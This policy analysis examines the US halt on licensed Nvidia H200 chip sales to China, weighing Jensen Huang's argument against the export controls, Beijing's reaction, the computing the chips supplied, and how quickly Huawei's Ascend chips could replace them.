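The White House's position is now harder to read. Trump approved the H200 sales and called Huang twice during his brief absence from Nvidia, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). But support for Huang doesn't necessarily extend to the sales, and the administration issued its rule on foreign data centers four days after he resigned. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick reportedly disagree about chip exports to China,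 according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026).

### Huang's case for selling

Huang argues that the United States loses more by leaving the Chinese market than by selling there. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said Nvidia's absence would give Chinese chipmakers customers and make China less reliant on American technology. The same month, he told the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US research group, that the bans had "largely backfired" and left Nvidia with no share of the Chinese market.

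The argument against the halt depends on software as well as chips. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, its programming platform, and adapting those programs to another company's chips takes time and money. A Chinese company that buys H200s therefore has a reason to stay with Nvidia. If it moves to Huawei, its orders pay for Huawei's research, its engineers help find faults in Huawei's software, and it has less reason to return once it has paid to adapt its programs.

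In early December Huang still defended licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence, and warned that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. But Beijing was reportedly already protecting that market by steering companies towards Chinese chips for inference. Selling H200s would therefore do much less to keep China reliant on Nvidia than Huang hopes, though developers would probably keep using CUDA for training.

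The halt denies China little if the country is quickly learning to do without Nvidia. If China still depends heavily on Nvidia, the halt hurts its developers now, while Huawei benefits later. Huang's case is therefore strongest over several years, and his opponents' case is strongest over the next few quarters. The MATCH Act is meant to avoid this trade-off by making it harder for Chinese factories to produce replacements for Nvidia's chips.

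Nvidia's lost revenue is a weaker argument against the halt. The licensed sales were about 2% of its third-quarter total, and other customers were waiting for its products.

### The response in China

China's government treats the controls as an attempt to hold the country back. In July Beijing denounced the chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 12 November Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, accused the United States of inventing spy stories as a pretext for blocking technology. She said China's progress came from its own innovation and open cooperation.

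Chinese state media put more weight on self-reliance. *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that tighter controls would have a limited direct effect because Nvidia had little room left to grow in China's high-end market. *Another Chip in the Wall* (Hovagim, 2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, went further, arguing that the controls had "incubated" China's chip industry by giving it a protected home market and citing Huang's April remarks in support.

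Beijing has an interest in persuading Americans that the controls don't work, so its media's agreement with Huang is weak evidence that he is right. It is also odd for Beijing to denounce controls that supposedly help Chinese industry. Officials probably do so because they want to control the supply themselves, letting in enough chips for developers but not so many that Huawei loses its customers.

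Academics were more cautious in interviews with Singapore's *Straits Times*. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, who advises China's foreign ministry, said people in China disagreed about whether to keep buying better-performing American chips or concentrate on domestic ones. Tighter US controls would strengthen those who favour domestic chips. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University expected more pressure on China in the short term, since it could not soon match Nvidia or the foreign companies that make advanced chips and memory. Ng (2026), in *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?*, also reports that shares in Alibaba, Tencent and the AI developer Z.ai fell on 13 November as investors worried about tighter controls. Those investors evidently doubted that Chinese alternatives were good enough yet.

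### How much computing the licensed chips added

The $2.4 billion probably paid for between 60,000 and 96,000 H200s. At about 1.5 kilowatts each, 80,000 would use 120 megawatts. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips have reached China, so one quarter of licensed sales would equal about 8% of that total by power use. The share by computing power would be lower if many of the other chips were newer, since newer chips do more work per watt.

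That is a small addition for the country but potentially a large one for a single company. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, states that the model's full training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, an earlier Hopper chip for China with about the same computing speed as the H200. With 10,000 H200s, roughly the number that several internet companies each obtained, a developer could do the same work in about 12 days. DeepSeek-V3 is two years old and leading models now need far more computing, but the chips would also be useful for the many smaller experiments that developers do before a large training run.

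The sales figure is a reasonable estimate of how much licensed computing Nvidia sold to China that quarter. It can't show who received the chips, whether they used them for training, or how much computing Chinese companies got by other means. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for suspected smuggling, has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, according to an 11 November letter to Lutnick and other officials, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). That is twice the third quarter's licensed sales. Investigators have not publicly established how many of those chips reached China, but if half did, they would have been worth as much as the licensed ones.

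### How quickly Huawei and others can replace Nvidia

Chinese chips are already good enough for some inference. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This is some of the best evidence for Huang's argument because DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run models on the chips, which other companies can reuse to leave Nvidia more cheaply.

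But serving users is easier to move to Huawei than training, and DeepSeek's statement does not show that Huawei can supply enough chips. In November, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centers, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI also found that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best ones use more energy for the same work. China's abundant electricity makes this inefficiency less of a problem but doesn't relieve the chip shortage.

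The comparison covers two sites, so it doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, but it suggests that a shortage of factory capacity limits Huawei more than a shortage of customers. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, a company that loses access to the H200 has to outbid another Chinese buyer for an Ascend or wait. Huawei gets higher prices and more certain orders, which may persuade it to build more factories, but those take years.

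Replacing the 80,000 H200s sold in the third quarter would also take roughly 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, based on peak speed. Huawei announced the Ascend 950 with a peak speed of one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the H200's.

Hovagim cites a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will hold about 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. Import limits raise that share even if Chinese suppliers make no more chips, so a 90% share would not by itself show that they had almost replaced Nvidia. If China installed 900,000 domestic chips and 100,000 foreign ones, the domestic share would be 90%. If it then let in another 800,000 foreign chips, the share would fall to 50% with no change in domestic production.

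Some Chinese companies paid $2.4 billion for an older American chip while Huawei was selling its Ascend chips, so the Ascend was not yet a full substitute for those buyers. One quarter of sales is too little evidence to judge how fast Huawei is catching up, particularly when Beijing was limiting the quantity.

### Whether Chinese companies would have bought more

They probably would have, given their large orders for Nvidia's weaker graphics cards and the high prices of H200 servers in mainland China. Reuters also reported on $3 billion of Chinese projects planned around Nvidia hardware.

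Even if all of the $3 billion went to licensed H200s, it would equal only about four months of sales at the recent pace, and plans can change before anyone places an order.

The $2.4 billion is best read as a minimum for Chinese demand at Nvidia's prices, because companies could buy only what Beijing let them import. It is unclear how long that demand would have lasted, since Beijing could have tightened its rules again as Huawei's output grew.

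The halt may reduce future demand for Nvidia's chips. Wu said Chinese companies would conclude that they could not rely on the United States, because it might tighten its restrictions at any time. A company that has lost its supply of H20s and then H200s has good reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips, even if Nvidia later offers to sell again.
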